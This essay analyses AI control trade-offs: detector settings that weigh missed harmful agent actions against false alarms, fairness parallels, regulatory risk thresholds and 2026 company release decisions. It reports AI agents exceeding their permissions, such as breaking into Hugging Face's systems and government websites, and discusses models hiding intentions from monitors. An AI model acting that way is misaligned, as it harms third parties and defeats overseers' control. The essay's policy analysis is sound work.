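OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that the company can make refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This gives third parties more protection, and most users notice nothing, but users OpenAI flags by mistake bear the burden of a less useful product.

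### Better tools still need settings

Suppose researchers then build a detector that catches 95 of the 100 harmful actions and stops only 500 harmless tasks. It misses fewer harmful actions than the old detector at its strict setting and stops fewer harmless tasks than the old detector at its lenient setting. The shared-harm view fits this research well because users and third parties both gain, so nobody has to rank the two groups to see that it is worth doing.

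The new detector will also have settings, though. Suppose that turning it up would catch 99 harmful actions and stop 5,000 harmless tasks. That would be four more catches and 4,500 more interruptions, or 1,125 interruptions for each extra catch. Someone who thinks a harmful action is as bad as 500 interruptions would leave the detector alone, and someone who puts the figure at 2,000 would turn it up. They would disagree about the new detector even though both would have chosen the strict setting on the old one.

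The company might also run more tasks because the new detector is better, just as the other company released its system once researchers had halved the risk. If it ran ten million tasks a day and the same share were harmful, the agents would attempt 1,000 harmful actions a day. The new detector would miss 50 of them, more than the old one missed at either setting.

Developers can also change the agents themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An improvement like this is worth more than a better detector because it reduces misses without adding false alarms.

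A model that commits no violations in a test may still commit some in use. If it passes 100 attempts without a violation, its true violation rate could still be about 3%. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce the 100 harmful actions a day in the example, so the company would still need a detector and have to choose its setting.

### The same two parts in fairness

Better prediction also helps in the fairness case, for example if researchers raise the recidivism tool's positive predictive value from 0.8 to 0.95 and lower its false negative rate from 0.2 to 0.05 in both groups.

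| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled high risk, old tool | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Wrongly labelled high risk, better tool | 25 (5%) | 10 (1.25%) |
| Reoffenders missed, old tool | 100 | 40 |
| Reoffenders missed, better tool | 25 | 10 |

Both groups gain, and so do the victims of crimes the old tool would have missed. People in Group A who would not have reoffended are still four times as likely to get the label as their counterparts in Group B, but the gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to under 4. So everyone can support some fairness research, and people will argue about some of the settings in research on control.

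The detector's setting is most like the court's cutoff for calling someone high risk. The conflict between groups that Chouldechova describes arises only when some users, like the security researchers, trigger more false alarms than others.

One remaining difference is that failing to flag a reoffender harms a few people, while failing to flag an AI agent that went on to start a takeover would harm everyone, including the users who had complained about interruptions. In that case, the users' interests would match those of third parties.

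If eight billion people each have 40 years left to live, they have about 2.8 million billion hours between them. The strict setting on the old detector uses up 50 hours for each extra harmful action it catches. On these rough figures, counting only the lives of people alive now, the strict setting is worthwhile if a missed action has more than about a one-in-56-trillion chance of killing everyone. Anyone who takes the danger seriously would put the chance higher than that, so they would all agree on the strict setting, whatever else they disagreed about.

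But the same reasoning can also justify switching the agents off. If each task saves a user one hour, the agents save about 100,000 hours for every harmful action that the strict setting misses. If each missed action has more than about a one-in-28-billion chance of killing everyone, the agents are not worth running. People then argue about whether to run the agents at all instead of which setting to use, and users who save an hour a day will accept more risk than strangers who save nothing. Nobody can estimate probabilities this small, so the company has to choose a policy without an estimate.

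Developers also have more control over agents than a court has over defendants. A court can offer support that makes reoffending less likely, but it can't retrain a person's aims. Technical work can therefore do more to reduce the conflict in AI control than in criminal justice, provided the training works outside the tests.

### Which problems researchers work on

Tools that would help everyone still compete for money and researchers' time. Lazar and Nelson wrote *AI safety on whose terms?* just after the UK government put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

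Besides wanting a larger share of the budget for present harms, Lazar and Nelson argue that the technical agenda is inadequate even for future dangers. They think only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as the software, can limit those dangers. The detector shows why they might be right. If managers routinely override its alarms to meet deadlines, making it more accurate will achieve little. Someone who cares only about preventing a takeover therefore has a reason to study how AI companies behave.

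Different goals can also require conflicting technical work. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims that researchers call "alignment". *Task reliability* means that a system does what its developers intend. *Social judiciousness* means that using it does not create or worsen harmful social trends. *Takeover avoidance* means that it does not pursue harmful effects in the world. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers intend and still make people addicted to it.

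Two of the examples concern loss of control directly. People worried about misinformation want to reduce hallucination, in which language models state falsehoods as facts. People worried about takeover may object unless specific countermeasures come with it, because a model that understands its situation better could also deceive its overseers better. Developers may also train a model so that its written reasoning never looks offensive or alarming. Users see better behaviour, but the model may learn to hide its intentions, which would remove a detector's best evidence.

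Jha and colleagues consider the objection that such disputes are only about values. They answer that "almost no one wishes for an AI takeover", so researchers who prefer other goals must disagree about the facts and think a takeover implausible. This is close to the shared-harm view, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Of two researchers who both put the chance of takeover at 2%, one might work on preventing it because so many people would die, while the other might work on biased medical software because it is harming patients now.

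Another objection is that the goals rarely conflict in practice, and Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several at once. Filtering harmful material out of training data can help with both takeover and social harms without losing much useful ability. Outside evaluation of models can also help with both, but evaluators have limited time. An evaluator with 100 hours of access has to divide them between testing whether a model can copy itself to another server and testing whether it treats demographic groups differently.

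We don't yet know how often the goals conflict. Most of the conflicts Jha and colleagues describe are possibilities, and they propose measuring, for example, how much reducing hallucination improves a model's ability to scheme. If the effect were small, the defence of shared technical work would be considerably stronger.

Researchers also make choices when they define the actions a detector should look for. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. Many use preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person likes better, and many have another AI model judge in place of people.

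Training a detector on majority answers can hide disagreement. Suppose a developer asks people whether the AI system running a country's ports was right to unload grain for a starving province against the government's orders, and 60% say yes. The detector will then allow similar actions, and the data will not record why the other 40% objected.

The criticism applies less clearly to research on control. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and kept later papers that treated values as a central subject. A rule such as "stay inside this network" needs much less interpretation than "be harmless", and a detector can enforce it without a theory of human values. Somebody still has to decide which networks are off limits and how many false alarms to tolerate.

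### How regulators set an acceptable risk

A company deciding whether to release a model faces the same kind of choice as with the detector, but on a larger scale. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare two ways of setting a limit. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of a harm. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that raised the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. A *capability threshold* specifies an ability, such as giving usable instructions for making the weapon, and requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

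AI companies had mostly used capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. Koessler and colleagues would keep relying on them for now, since estimates of AI risk are unreliable. But they want companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. A company that doesn't set an acceptable level of risk still accepts some level without saying what it is.

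They found three methods that regulators in other industries use to choose the level.

The first is *revealed preference*, which is based on the risks people already take in ordinary life, such as driving. But these people get the benefit themselves, as workers do when they are paid for dangerous jobs.

Most regulators copy their risk limits from other industries or countries. Many cap any one person's risk of death at one in a million per year, but they agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference, so anyone who copies a limit has to choose which one to copy.

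Some of these limits tighten faster than the number of deaths rises. The limit for the Dutch nuclear industry is a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and it falls by a factor of 100 each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. An accident that kills 1,000 must therefore have a yearly probability below one in a billion. Extended to all eight billion people, the limit would be about one in 64 billion trillion, too low for any company to show that it had met it. Dutch regulators did not write the rule for extinction, but it points towards far more caution than the economic models in which a planner accepts a risk of 35% or more.

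A few regulators have instead used cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators calculated airlines' revenue per death caused by aviation, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that many benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue. Revenue also does not show who benefits. A billion dollars from rich customers counts the same as a billion from poor ones, and people who face the danger without buying anything are not counted.

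Cost-benefit analysis also requires a decision about how much to spend on safety. Many industries set two limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, a company must commonly keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. A regulator that applied this rule to AI would have to decide whether, say, a six-month delay was grossly disproportionate to a small gain in safety. A patient waiting for a new drug might answer differently from a healthy person.

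Uncertainty makes the choice harder. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk from any release below 1%, but its estimates can be ten times too high or too low. If it allows every system with an estimate below 1%, it may release one whose true risk is almost 10%. If it allows only systems with estimates below 0.1%, it will keep out everything with a true risk above 1%, but it will also block some systems whose true risk is barely 0.01%. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. That favours caution about takeover, but it doesn't settle how many safe systems a regulator should be willing to block.

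A limit can also depend on who is at risk. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI regulator might similarly tolerate less risk of cyberattacks on hospitals than on online shops.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set these limits. They also think regulators have better incentives, because companies do not bear all of the harm they might cause. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk, so regulators may need to make their own estimates.

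When a company decides whether to release a system, it often makes sense to count only the danger the system adds to what already exists. But if the company also treats the systems its rivals are about to release as if they already existed, its own may seem to add almost no danger. Every company could then act recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Who set the limits in 2026

AI companies made most of these decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act, but for the most serious risks the company also relies on its own Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond the law in places. The Preparedness Framework may also define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore has some freedom to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk of one is too much.

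OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest example of how it used that freedom. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not wait for proof of danger, so if Astra had turned out to be harmless, the delay would have burdened the company and its future customers. Waiting for proof might instead have left the owners of other computer systems to bear the harm if the abilities were real.

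The decision also covered training. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it raised its safety and security standards, and restarted a large one on August 28.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, or it may have been willing to accept more risk. Outsiders whose servers might be attacked by either company's agents would want to know which explanation is right, but they had no part in either company's decision.

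In September, OpenAI delayed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying after a failure will finish more of its user's work, but it may also look harder for a way around a security restriction. Customers lose if the bar is too high, but if it is too low, the losses fall on people such as the operators of the government websites that OpenAI's agents had already entered without permission.

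OpenAI's delay is evidence against the idea that a company will always choose the option that burdens it least. It is weaker evidence that companies can be left to make such choices themselves, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure. It had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

Two months later, OpenAI proposed that companies set limits together. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Companies would need safeguards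 in place before each step up in capability, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. If they are right, no improvement in alignment research would remove the need to limit capability, and any limit makes people wait for what a more capable system could do. Sick people might wait longer for treatments if companies set the limit too low, and everyone would be exposed to the risk of losing control if they set it too high.

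The companies would also have to agree on how to measure the gap between AI and human abilities. A measure based on exam questions would do little to restrict a system that was mediocre at exams but very good at breaking into computers. It would also slow some companies before others, depending on what their models did best, so each company would have a reason to favour a measure on which its own models scored low.

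Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future by building it. Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, their position sets no limit on acceptable risk, so people with very different limits could agree with it.

The proposal does not depend on governments either. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says it will work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support", though it also wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Voluntary standards could take effect sooner than a law, but the people who would bear most of the errors would have no vote on the standards.

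A law could give them one through their governments, but it would have to settle what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Suppose companies want to release 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and tests give the results below.

| Test result | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 60 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 35 | 3 |
| Clearly dangerous | 0 | 2 |

If a company has to prove that its model is safe, the law keeps all five dangerous models off the market, but it also keeps out 35 safe ones that customers could have used. If the government has to prove in court that a model is dangerous, all 95 safe models are released, along with three dangerous ones. Better tests would move models out of the middle row, which would help under either law. For the models that remain there, legislators have to choose between making customers wait and exposing everyone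 else to the danger.
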